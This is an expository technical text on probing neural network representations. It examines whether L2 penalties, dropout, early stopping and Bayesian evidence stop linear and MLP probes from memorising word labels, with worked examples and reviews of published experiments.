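A network may contain an answer and still not output it. When Datta and colleagues asked the letter-counting models to choose between counts of 1, 2 and 3, most did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, although probes could read the correct count from their activations. Control tasks, untrained networks and separate test words help to explain where a probe's score comes from, but they do not show that the network uses the property.

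To find out whether a network uses the information a linear probe reads, researchers often remove the direction the probe found and check whether the network gets worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can leave the information in place. Suppose a representation stores the same label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the label. The network's accuracy may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, and neither outcome shows whether it needs the label.

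Real networks behaved similarly. One small model was trained to track whether a string of 0s and 1s had so far contained an odd number of 1s. A probe of this model was right 98.7 per cent of the time before the removal, and a newly trained probe was right 98.8 per cent of the time afterwards. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every such removal.

A stricter test keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats guessing or a preset limit is reached, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, this reduced accuracy above chance by 71 per cent in Pythia-160M and by 89 per cent in Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture. Removing random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. This is much better evidence that the models rely on what the probes found, although in most runs linear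 probes could still read some of the information when the limit was reached.

In one run of a smaller Mamba model, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, barely better than guessing, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The information may have remained in a non-linear form, which this method does not remove.

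## What an L2 penalty does to a probe, and why memorised labels can survive it

A probe can memorise labels even when an L2 penalty keeps its weights small. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest score, and small weights can rank the labels in the same order as large ones.

### Discouraging a solution or ruling it out

An L2 penalty, unlike a limit on rank, leaves a probe able to express every function it could before. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues say that a limit on rank reduces the probe's capacity, while a penalty only biases training towards some of the functions the probe can represent. They make this point about a penalty on the nuclear norm, another measure of the size of the weights, but it also holds for L2.

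A bias could still be enough if it steered training away from memorised labels. Restating the penalty helps show when it does. In *Ridge Regularization* (ridge is the statisticians' name for L2), Hastie (2020) notes that the weights which minimise loss plus penalty also minimise the loss alone among all weight vectors up to a certain length. So the penalty amounts to a limit on the length of the weight vector $w$.

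The length of $w$ has no effect on the predictions of a probe with two labels and no constant term. The probe predicts one label when the score $w \cdot h$ is positive and the other when it is negative, and halving $w$ halves every score without changing its sign. A penalty can therefore change such a probe's accuracy only by changing the direction of $w$.

### Labels that survive any penalty

The following worked example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the word types have vectors $h_v$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Each type has a random label $y_v$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and makes up a share $p_v$ of the training tokens. Without a constant term, training minimises

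$$\sum_v p_v \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_v\, w\cdot h_v}\right) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Write $m_v = y_v\, w\cdot h_v$ for the score in favour of the correct label, so that the probe is right about type $v$ whenever $m_v$ is positive. Because the vectors are orthogonal, the squared length of $w$ is the sum of the squared $m_v$. (Any part of $w$ at right angles to all the word vectors would add to the penalty without changing a score, so training removes it.) The problem then splits into a separate one for each word type:

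$$\sum_v \left[\,p_v \log\!\left(1+e^{-m_v}\right) + \lambda m_v^2\,\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2\lambda m_v = \frac{p_v}{1+e^{m_v}}$$

The right-hand side is always positive, so $m_v$ is positive at every finite $\lambda$. With 100 equally frequent word types, the solution is:

| $\lambda$ | Probability given to the correct label (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 99.5 | 100 |
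| 0.0005 | 83.7 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 51.2 | 100 |
| 5 | 50.01 | 100 |

Making the penalty a million times stronger removes nearly all of the probe's confidence but does not reduce its accuracy on the memorised labels. The result is the same on new sentences that use the same words. Cross-entropy loss on the control task rises from 0.005 to 0.693, the value for guessing, but this does not affect selectivity, which is calculated from accuracy.

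Neither the choice of loss nor the number of labels makes a difference here. With squared loss and one orthonormal vector per label, Hastie's formula for the fitted values reduces to $y_v/(1+\lambda)$, which again has the right sign at any $\lambda$. With 45 tags, each word type has its own column of 45 scores, and the correct tag has the highest score in every column.

### When word vectors overlap

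Real word vectors are not orthogonal. To see what a strong penalty does to them, consider the limit of a very large $\lambda$. All scores are then close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, and every training example pulls on $w$ with the same force. The weights end up pointing along

$$\sum_i y_i h_i$$

which is the sum of all vectors with one label minus the sum of all vectors with the other. If both labels are equally common, this is the direction from one class mean to the other. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, found the same limit for squared loss: as the penalty grows, the classifier performs like one that simply averages the vectors $y_i h_i$.

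At the other extreme, with no penalty, gradient descent on separable data gradually turns $w$ towards the direction with the widest margin. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that if the training vectors are nearly orthogonal and similar in length, this direction is close to that of a plain average of the $y_i h_i$. Under these conditions, the two extremes of $\lambda$ lead to similar directions, so changing the penalty has little effect on the direction of $w$. The orthogonality condition is strict. For 100 vectors of equal length, the inner product of any two must be at most 1/300 of their squared length. The widest-margin direction is then a weighted average of the $y_i h_i$ in which no weight is more than three times another.

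With larger overlaps, a strong penalty does cause errors. If all word types are equally frequent, the averaged direction gives type $u$ a score proportional to

$$y_u + \sum_{v\neq u} y_v\,(h_v\cdot h_u)$$

The first term is the word's own stored label, and the sum is interference from all the other words. Suppose that the $V$ vectors point in random directions in $d$ dimensions. Two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{V/d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$, the share of random labels that survive even an infinitely strong penalty is about:

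| Word types | Labels still correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 400 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.9 |
| 4,096 | 84.1 |
| 8,192 | 76.0 |
| 40,000 | 62.6 |

By Cover's theorem, an unpenalised probe could store all 4,096 labels in the third row. L2 therefore reduces memorisation here, but the effect is large only with thousands of word types, and even then the probe does much better than guessing.

In real text, some words are also far more frequent than others. A frequent word contributes more to the average, so its own label easily outweighs the interference, while a rare word's label may be lost. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked this out for linear regression on orthogonal features that are either 0 or 1. If a feature is 1 in a share $q$ of $n$ examples and the labels contain no noise, ridge keeps this fraction of its true coefficient:

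$$\frac{n(q-q^2)}{n(q-q^2)+\lambda}$$

When the loss is summed over a million tokens instead of averaged, and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the coefficient for a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text keeps 98 per cent of its size, while that for a word that occurs ten times keeps 1 per cent. The penalty therefore mostly affects rare words, which contribute little to a control task's score.

### A constant term and unequal classes

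Most probes have a constant term, and researchers usually leave it out of the penalty, as Hastie and *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) both note. A strong penalty shrinks $w$ but not the constant, which takes a value that favours the more common label. Once the constant outweighs the score from $w$, the probe predicts the more common label for every word.

The illustration can be extended to cover this. Let there be 100 equally frequent words, 70 nouns and 30 verbs. Each word's vector has a direction of its own, as before, plus one coordinate that all words share, which is $+1$ for nouns and $-1$ for verbs. The real task is to tell nouns from verbs. The control task uses random labels that are also split 70 to 30 and have nothing to do with part of speech. Solving for the best weights gives:

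| $\lambda$ | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0027 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.0027 to 0.23 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| above 0.23 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In the middle range, the penalty works as intended, cancelling the stored labels but not the weight on the shared coordinate. Each stored label helps only one word in a hundred, while the shared weight helps every word, so cancelling the shared weight takes a penalty about 85 times as strong. In the top range, accuracy has fallen on both the real task and the control task, and a researcher who saw only the low control score might think the penalty had worked.

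So an L2 penalty can prevent memorisation if the property lies in a direction that many words share and $\lambda$ is in the right range. Hewitt and Liang found settings that worked for real probes, but not over a broad range. The example suggests several reasons why the right setting is hard to find.

### The penalty depends on the scale of the activations

If every activation is multiplied by $s$, a probe can produce the same scores with weights divided by $s$. The squared length of $w$ falls by a factor of $s^2$, so the same $\lambda$ has much less effect. With $s = 10$, the useful range of $\lambda$ in the example moves from 0.0027–0.23 to 0.27–23.

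This can mislead anyone who compares layers. Suppose two layers contain the same information, but one has activations ten times as large. With $\lambda = 0.1$ on both, selectivity would be 30 points on the layer with small activations and zero on the other. The difference would come from the scale of the activations, not from how the layers encode parts of speech.

The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gao and colleagues do this separately for each layer, so that a few coordinates with high variance don't dominate the tuning of $\lambda$. Standardising removes the effect of overall scale, but it also changes the probe. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) points out that it is equivalent to multiplying the penalty on each raw feature by that feature's variance. A coordinate that varies a lot, perhaps because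 the network makes heavy use of it, is therefore penalised more heavily. In one of that paper's comparisons, ridge classifiers reached an AUC of 0.86 with standardised features and 0.76 without. Larsson and Wallin conclude that normalisation is part of the model and not just a preprocessing step.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on how the researcher adds up the loss. Hewitt and Liang did not normalise their penalty constants by batch size. Gao and colleagues average the loss over the training examples, and lower $\lambda$ in proportion when they retrain a probe on a larger set. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 may therefore penalise a probe much more strongly in one paper than in another.

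Scale may also have affected a result in *Pareto Probing*. When Pimentel and colleagues penalised the nuclear norm of linear probes, one-hot word vectors appeared to give better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. But they kept BERT's vectors fixed and trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe. Their objective penalises only the probe's weights, so training could enlarge the word vectors and shrink the weights without changing any score. This may have made the one-hot probes look simpler than they were.

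### Ridge shrinks some directions more than others

Even after standardising, a penalty does not shrink all directions equally. Principal components are the directions along which the training activations vary most, second most and so on. Let $d_j^2$ be the sum of the squared (centred) activations along component $j$. Hastie shows that in linear regression, ridge multiplies the part of the fit along that component by

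$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 10$, a component with $d_j^2 = 1{,}000$ keeps 99 per cent of its unpenalised value, one with 10 keeps half, and one with 0.1 keeps 1 per cent. *Double Descent* (2024) makes the same point for problems with more features than examples, where ridge differs substantially from the shortest unpenalised solution only along low-variance directions.

A memorised label therefore survives best when the information that identifies the word lies in high-variance directions. This is plausible for many layers, since the vectors of different words may well differ more than the vectors of one word in different sentences. A grammatical property that appears only as a small, consistent shift would lie in a low-variance direction, so the penalty would erase it before the word labels and make the probe *less* selective.

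Ridge can also do the reverse, removing most of the random labels and leaving the real property nearly intact, if the property is aligned with a few high-variance components. Random labels have no preferred direction, so with $n$ equally frequent word types, each component accounts on average for only $1/n$ of them. To store them all, a probe also needs the low-variance components. Which case applies depends on the representation and can't be determined from λ alone.

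Wang and Thrampoulidis found a similar dependence in errors on new data. When the variance was spread fairly evenly over many directions, a stronger penalty always helped, and simple averaging was best. When one direction had far more variance than the others and did not help tell the classes apart, a stronger penalty could increase the error, and sometimes no penalty was best. The penalty did little to reduce the classifier's reliance on that noisy direction.

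### Tuning rewards useful memories

Most researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, as Gao and colleagues do for each combination of model, layer and concept. This helps make a probe accurate on new data, but it is a poor way to stop the probe from memorising words, because a stored tag is usually right when the word appears again in a new sentence. If a stronger penalty erased such tags, held-out accuracy would fall, and the researcher would choose a weaker one.

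In the noun–verb example, held-out accuracy on the real task is 100 per cent for every $\lambda$ up to 0.23, so it gives no reason to prefer values where the probe fails the control task over values where it succeeds.

Hewitt and Liang warn that regularising to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy "is insufficient if one is interested in selectivity". Because the linear probes in *Pareto Probing* have few features compared with the number of training examples, Pimentel and colleagues expect underfitting to be the main problem and any regularisation to lower test accuracy. Ordinary tuning would select a penalty close to zero for such a probe.

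A researcher can make tuning more useful by choosing $\lambda$ based on accuracy on words that do not occur in the training set, where stored labels don't help. Another option is to train a control probe at each $\lambda$ and look for a value that lowers accuracy on the control task but not on the real task, which is how Hewitt and Liang used selectivity.

### Probes with hidden layers

In an MLP probe, the size of the weights is an even looser guide to what the probe computes. For any positive number $c$,

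$$\text{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights $u$ by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights $v$ by $c$ leaves the probe's output unchanged. A penalty on only one of the two layers can therefore be avoided by moving the scale to the other. With a penalty on both, training looks for the cheapest balance, and the lowest possible cost of the unit is

$$\min_c\left(c^2\lVert u\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{c^2}\right) = 2\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$$

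Halving a hidden unit's contribution to an MLP's output halves its penalty, whereas halving a weight in a linear probe cuts the penalty to a quarter. When a linear probe's weight is already near zero, shrinking it further barely reduces the penalty, which is why ridge coefficients approach zero without reaching it. In an MLP, shrinking a unit's contribution by a given amount reduces the penalty equally, however small the contribution already is, so a strong enough penalty can switch off a weak unit completely. L2 can thus reduce the number of hidden units an MLP uses, although all of them remain available.

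#### Two matrices instead of one

Theory is clearest for a linear map written as the product of two matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) studies this case because language models multiply pairs of weight matrices in their attention layers. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of several independent directions, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. An L2 penalty on a single matrix penalises the sum of its squared singular values, which is the squared Frobenius norm. Kobayashi and colleagues show that an L2 penalty on two factors has the same minima as a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of the product's singular values without squaring.

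A matrix with singular values 5 and 0 and a matrix with singular values 3 and 4 both have a Frobenius norm of 5, so an ordinary L2 penalty penalises them equally. Their nuclear norms are 5 and 7, so an L2 penalty on two factors whose product is the matrix favours the first, which has rank one.

Kobayashi and colleagues also solved a simple regression problem exactly. A single matrix keeps every singular value $s$ of the unpenalised solution but shrinks it to $s/(1+\lambda)$. With two factors, the singular value becomes $s-\lambda$, or zero if $s$ is no larger than $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.4$:

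| Unpenalised singular value | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 on a single matrix | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| L2 on two factors | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The single matrix still has rank five, while the product of the two factors has rank three. The effect also occurs in practice. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that weight decay on an image network with factorised layers penalised the nuclear norm throughout training. The paper proposed penalising the Frobenius norm of the product instead, which gave better models.

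So two linear probes that can represent exactly the same functions may respond differently to the same penalty. Hewitt and Liang wrote the weight matrix of their linear probes as a product $LR$ to limit its rank, and they describe their default as "rank-1000", although 45 tags allow a rank of at most 45. If the default probe was also factorised, as this suggests, weight decay on it favoured low rank, unlike weight decay on an ordinary weight matrix. With only two labels, this preference has no effect, because the weight matrix reduces to a single vector with one singular value. Penalising the factors shrinks that vector at a different rate from penalising the vector directly, but both lead to the same set of possible solutions.

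*Pareto Probing* equates a penalty on the squared nuclear norm with a Gaussian prior on the weights, but its formula for that prior contains the squared Frobenius norm. These norms differ. For singular values of 3 and 4, the squared nuclear norm is 49 and the squared Frobenius norm is 25. Hastie correctly matches the Gaussian prior to ordinary ridge.

#### Normalisation layers

Some networks rescale the input to each hidden layer to a standard mean and spread. *Batch normalisation* computes the mean and spread over a batch of examples, and *layer normalisation* computes them over all the units in a layer. Multiplying the weights before such a step by any positive number does not change the output, because the normalisation divides that number out. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that an L2 penalty on these weights does not make the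 learned function simpler.

The penalty does affect training. When the weights are small, a step of a given size changes their direction more, so the effective learning rate of plain gradient descent is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate that the researcher set. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that this accounts for nearly all of the improvement that weight decay brings in batch-normalised networks, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a similar finding by Hoffer and colleagues from the same year. Larger steps make training noisier, and noise can itself discourage overfitting, so weight decay may still help such a probe. But it then works as a change to the learning rate, not as a charge for storing labels.

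This applies only to probes with normalisation layers. Hewitt and Liang's formulas for their MLP probes include none, so the L2 penalty did affect the functions those probes computed.

### What small weights guarantee

There is a serious theoretical case for penalising weights. In 1998, Peter Bartlett proved that how well a neural network generalises can depend on the size of its weights and not on how many it has. The result covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, in which the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most $A$. For $N$ training examples with $d$ features, the network's error rate on new data exceeds an error estimate from the training set by at most about

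$$A^3\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{N}}$$

leaving out some smaller factors. The number of hidden units does not appear in it. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units and small weights may therefore generalise better than its parameter count suggests.

For linear probes, a standard bound of the same kind uses the length of $w$. Call a training example *safe* if the score for its correct label is at least 1. If no activation vector is longer than $R$ and $w$ is no longer than $B$, then, leaving out a small term for unlucky samples,

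$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{share of unsafe training examples} + \frac{2RB}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The length of the weight vector matters here, though it did not matter for accuracy, because an example is safe only if its score is at least 1. Tiny weights can give every score the right sign but leave all of them below 1.

It also shows why a rule incurs a smaller penalty than a list of memorised labels. In the noun–verb example, a weight of 1 on the shared coordinate classifies all 100 words with a safe margin on the real task, with a squared length of 1. Fitting the control labels takes a weight of about 1 on each word's own direction, so the squared length is about 100. For 10,000 words it would be about 10,000, while the rule's would still be 1. An L2 penalty therefore favours shared directions over stored labels, which produced the useful middle range of $\lambda$.

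In an MLP, the link between memorising and weight size is less regular. *How does memorization affect l2?*, a blog post partly written by an AI agent, describes a small MLP trained on random labels without a penalty. The length of its weight vector grew more during training as the number of examples increased to about 3,200, but grew less with larger training sets. The post suggests that the peak comes where the training set matches what the network can store, and that beyond it the examples pull the weights in conflicting directions. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single set-up with 1,000 training steps, but it is a reason not to treat small weights in an MLP as a sign that little was memorised.

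A more basic limitation is that these bounds concern the gap between training and test error. Suppose the 100 words occur a million times in the training text, and treat the tokens as independent draws. The vectors in the example have a squared length of 2, so for the control probe, which has memorised everything, the last term of the linear bound is

$$\frac{2\times\sqrt{2}\times 10}{1{,}000} \approx 0.028$$

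The theory thus guarantees that the control probe has an error rate of at most about 3 per cent on new text. The guarantee is correct, because the same words recur with the same labels, but we cannot infer from it whether the network or the probe supplied those labels.

The bound becomes more informative if the researcher tests on new words. The sample is then 100 word types instead of a million tokens, and the last term rises to 2.8 for the control probe. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound that high rules nothing out. For the probe that uses the shared coordinate, the term is 0.28. With 10,000 word types it would fall to 0.028, while the control probe's would still be 2.8. Weight length can therefore distinguish a general rule from a list of labels, but only when the sample is counted in word types.

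An L2 penalty cannot show whether the model or the probe applied the rule. An MLP probe that computes XOR itself from two bits needs weights whose squares sum to only 6, however many examples it trains on.

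## Weight decay, dropout and early stopping in experiments

In theory, an L2 penalty can either leave memorised labels intact or remove them while keeping the real property. The outcome depends on the representation and on $\lambda$, so we need experiments to find out how real probes behave.

### Networks that fit random labels

Researchers knew before control tasks existed that weight decay need not stop a network from memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. An MLP with three hidden layers and a version of the image network Inception both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set without regularisation, and did so again with weight decay. AlexNet, an older image network, learned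 99.8 per cent of the random labels without weight decay but failed to converge with it.

They repeated the test on ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the labels without regularisation, and still learned about 90 per cent with weight decay and dropout. They concluded that regularisation may improve a network's accuracy on new data but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy there.

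The MLPs are the closest match to a probe, since Inception's normalisation layers cancel out the size of the weights. The AlexNet result shows that weight decay sometimes prevents memorisation. But each image's label was chosen at random, so the experiments cannot show how weight decay affects memorised labels that a probe can reuse on new data.

### Weight decay on dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang tested this with their control tasks. They trained probes on ELMo's first layer with weight decay of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, as well as none, and used selectivity to pick a good setting for each probe by hand. For two of the probes that predict dependency edges, they chose weight decay:

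| Probe | Weight decay | Real edges (%) | Control edges (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1 | 0 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-1 | 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Weight decay reduced memorisation in MLP-1. Accuracy on the control edges fell by 8.7 points, to 84.3 per cent, compared with a fall of 1.8 points on the real ones. But the probe still learned most of the random labels. Guessing among the three attachment rules is right about a third of the time, so 84.3 per cent accuracy means that the probe had learned the rule for roughly three quarters of the words, down from about 90 per cent of words without the penalty.

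The bilinear probe's selectivity rose for a different reason. With the penalty, its control accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but its accuracy on the real edges rose by more. The gain in selectivity is therefore not evidence that the probe memorised less.

The results also include a selective MLP-2, which scores 92.8 per cent on real edges and 89.8 on control edges, but it is unclear whether weight decay made it selective. According to the paper's text, this probe used weight decay of 0.1, but according to the caption of the results table, it used a hidden layer of 50 units.

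For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang limited the size of the probes instead. They report that the right amount of weight decay can also produce accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges, but that it is unclear how to choose that amount. They write that, of all the methods they tried, those that worked did so "never for a broad range of hyperparameters". The figures in the table are therefore close to the best that weight decay achieved in this sweep, and a researcher who picked a value without training control probes could easily have got worse results.

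### Dropout

At the time, dropout was the most popular way to regularise a probe. It sets a random share $p$ of the numbers entering a layer to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Hewitt and Liang tried values of $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8. They applied dropout to the input of the linear and bilinear probes, and in the MLPs also to the output of each hidden layer. The table shows what changed, in percentage points, at $p = 0.4$:

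| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity before | Selectivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | −0.1 | −3.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech, MLP-2 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | +1.4 | −8.7 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Edges, MLP-1 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Edges, MLP-2 | +0.8 | +1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

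Dropout raised every MLP's accuracy on both the real task and the random labels. Anyone who judged it only by held-out accuracy on the real task would have kept it. This illustrates Hewitt and Liang's warning that closing the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough for selectivity. A likely explanation is that dropout forces an MLP to recognise each word from several features at once, so it recalls the stored label more reliably when the word appears in a new sentence with a slightly different vector.

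For linear and bilinear probes, dropout did make memorising harder. With a linear probe and squared loss, one can work out why it resembles an L2 penalty. If the surviving inputs are scaled up by $1/(1-p)$ to make up for the missing ones, then averaging over all the random choices adds this term to the loss:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{ij}^2\right)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of the vector for token $i$. This L2 penalty scales each squared weight in proportion to the average square of its input, so its strength, unlike an ordinary penalty's, does not depend on the overall scale of the activations. The result holds only approximately for cross-entropy loss, but it suggests that a given $p$ should carry over between layers and networks better than a given $\lambda$.

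On dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity was 16.7 with dropout and 7.9 with the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose for it. This contradicts their statement that the right settings beat dropout in all cases. Their broader conclusion about MLPs still holds, since dropout had no consistent effect on MLPs. Of the two MLPs tested on dependency edges, $p = 0.4$ helped only MLP-1 and $p = 0.6$ helped only MLP-2.

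### Early stopping

Early stopping had little effect on selectivity in part-of-speech tagging when Hewitt and Liang limited training to between 1,500 and 50,000 steps. Their default was up to 100,000 steps, or about 40 passes through the training data. Stopping early would reduce memorisation if a probe learned general rules faster than it learned the labels of individual words. However, even 1,500 steps cover more than half of the training sentences, in which a common word occurs thousands of times, so the probe has plenty of opportunity to store its label.

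Early stopping made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges, although the paper elsewhere lists early stopping and dropout as the two methods that did not work. Zhu and Rudzicz found that stopping before about 24,000 steps, or four passes through their data, could make probes less selective, and that training longer brought little improvement.

### Two later sweeps of weight decay

The large sweep by Zhu and Rudzicz described earlier included weight decay of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A small amount, such as 0.01, was better than a large one on both selectivity and gain. This agrees with the settings of 0.01 and 0.1 that worked for ELMo. But the two studies used different networks, whose activations may differ in scale, so the same weight decay may not be an equally strong penalty in both.

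Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, found almost no effect. They asked whether BERT's vectors encode which sentence patterns a verb allows. English speakers can say "Jack sprayed the wall with paint", for example, but not "Tamara poured the bowl with water". The control task gave each verb a random yes or no in place of the right answer. They used L2 penalties of 0.01 to 1:

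| Probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Linear, no penalty | 0.420 |
| Linear, best penalty (0.1) | 0.431 |
| MLPs, no penalty | 0.397 |

The L2 penalty barely changed accuracy on the real task, which was about 98.5 per cent. Yi and colleagues describe L2 as an effective way to increase selectivity, but judged the gain of about 0.01 too small to justify using it. With 343 verbs, that gain is a difference of about four correct answers.

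The experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. No verb occurred in both the training and the test data, so the control score measured only guessing. About 71 per cent of verbs do not allow the pattern, and the random labels had similar proportions. A probe that guessed "no" at random 71 per cent of the time would get about 58 per cent of the control labels right, and the linear probe without a penalty got about 56.5 per cent.

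On such a split, a strong penalty could even lower selectivity. If it erased all the stored labels and left only the constant term, the control probe would predict "no" for every verb and be right about 71 per cent of the time. Selectivity would then fall to about 0.27, even though the probe had stopped memorising. The result is therefore weak evidence against weight decay.

### Choosing the penalty by Bayesian evidence

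The strongest defence of regularised probes is *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, by Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021). They argue that overfitting causes the nonsensical results of some probing studies, such as random representations that do as well as trained ones. They propose choosing the type of probe and the strength of the penalty by a statistical criterion that accounts for complexity.

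They start from the fact that an L2 penalty is equivalent to an assumption about the weights. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, we expect each weight to come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The most probable weights after seeing $N$ labelled examples are then the ones that minimise the average cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, with

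$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2N\sigma^2}$$

A strong penalty corresponds to a narrow Gaussian, and so to a firm expectation that the weights are close to zero. To compare different values of $\sigma$, Immer and colleagues use the *evidence*, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the weights that the Gaussian could produce:

$$p(y \mid h, \sigma) = \int p(y \mid h, w)\; p(w \mid \sigma)\; dw$$

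The evidence is highest when the Gaussian has an intermediate width. If it is too narrow, hardly any weights drawn from it fit the labels well. If it is too wide, the probe could fit many different labellings, so the observed one gets only a small share of the probability.

The noun–verb example from the previous section, with its 100 word-specific directions and one shared coordinate, shows what this adds to accuracy. With a very weak penalty, the probe made no mistakes on the real or random labels. The evidence is the probability that the probe gets every word right when its weights are drawn at random from a very wide Gaussian and it has no constant term. On the real task, the probe gets every word right when the weight on the shared coordinate outweighs every wrong contribution from the words' own directions. That weight must then be the largest of 101 independent random numbers from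 the same distribution, which has a probability of 1/101. With random labels, every word has to come out right more or less separately, so the probability is roughly 1 in $10^{30}$.

So the evidence distinguishes a shared rule from a list of stored labels even where accuracy does not. It can be more useful if each weight has its own penalty, which Immer and colleagues also tried, using a method called automatic relevance determination. In the example, very strong penalties on the 100 word-specific weights would leave only the shared weight and raise the evidence from 1/101 to 1/2.

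Maximising the evidence can still select a probe that memorises. Suppose the vectors encode only word identity, and each of 100 words occurs ten times, always with the same binary label. A probe that ignores the vectors gives the labels a probability of $2^{-1000}$, while one that can store a label for each word gives them about $2^{-100}$. The evidence is therefore higher for the weak penalty, and the probe memorises. But each stored label halves the evidence, so the representation scores lower than one that supports a general rule. Immer and colleagues note that the evidence is closely connected to measures based on description length.

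#### What they found

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for real probes. Immer and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian around the trained weights, and adjusted the penalties during training to increase the estimate. In most experiments they used one penalty for each layer's weights and another for its biases. Their probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers of 100 units. They tested these probes on 28 tasks, ranging from part of speech, tense and case in six languages to questions about whole English sentences.

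Random representations never had higher evidence than trained ones. For a random representation, the best probe was always linear and probably just predicted the most common label. This is reassuring, but the test was easy, because each token got a fresh random vector that carried no information. The random networks that had caused problems in earlier studies still let a probe recognise words. Immer and colleagues came closer to that case with a representation that gives each word type its own fixed random vector. As expected, it had higher evidence than the fresh random vectors, since a probe can use it to store each word's usual label.

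They also showed that linear probes can overfit. On German tasks with multilingual BERT, weakening the penalty widened the gap between training and test loss and lowered the evidence. Their training and test data shared no words, so the gap reflects what a probe has learned about individual words, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's data most test words also occur in training, so memorised labels help to close the gap. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement about whether regularisation helps.

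When each weight had its own penalty, the best linear probe for English parts of speech set many of its weights to zero. This happened with every representation tested.

For most tasks on single words or pairs of words, the evidence was higher for a probe with a hidden layer than for a linear one, unless the representation was random. Immer and colleagues conclude that researchers should not choose linear probes just because they are simple. For two of the sentence tasks, a linear probe had the highest evidence for every representation, but that evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors, so these probes may have ignored the representation.

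This is a convincing reply to the worry about memorising, but it is less helpful against the worry that the probe computes the property itself. An MLP that computes XOR from two bits has to learn the rule only once, so with enough examples its evidence will be far higher than that of a linear probe, which cannot learn the rule. Immer and colleagues treat the representation and the probe as a single model and ask how well the pair suits a task, without trying to establish which of the two computes the property.

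### Tuned penalties on large language models

Gao and colleagues use probes to steer language models. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and adding that direction to a model's activations can change its output, for instance by making a film review more positive. Their method, RAPTOR, is a linear probe whose L2 penalty they tune on held-out data, as described in the previous section. They try 100 values of $\lambda$ for each model, layer and concept.

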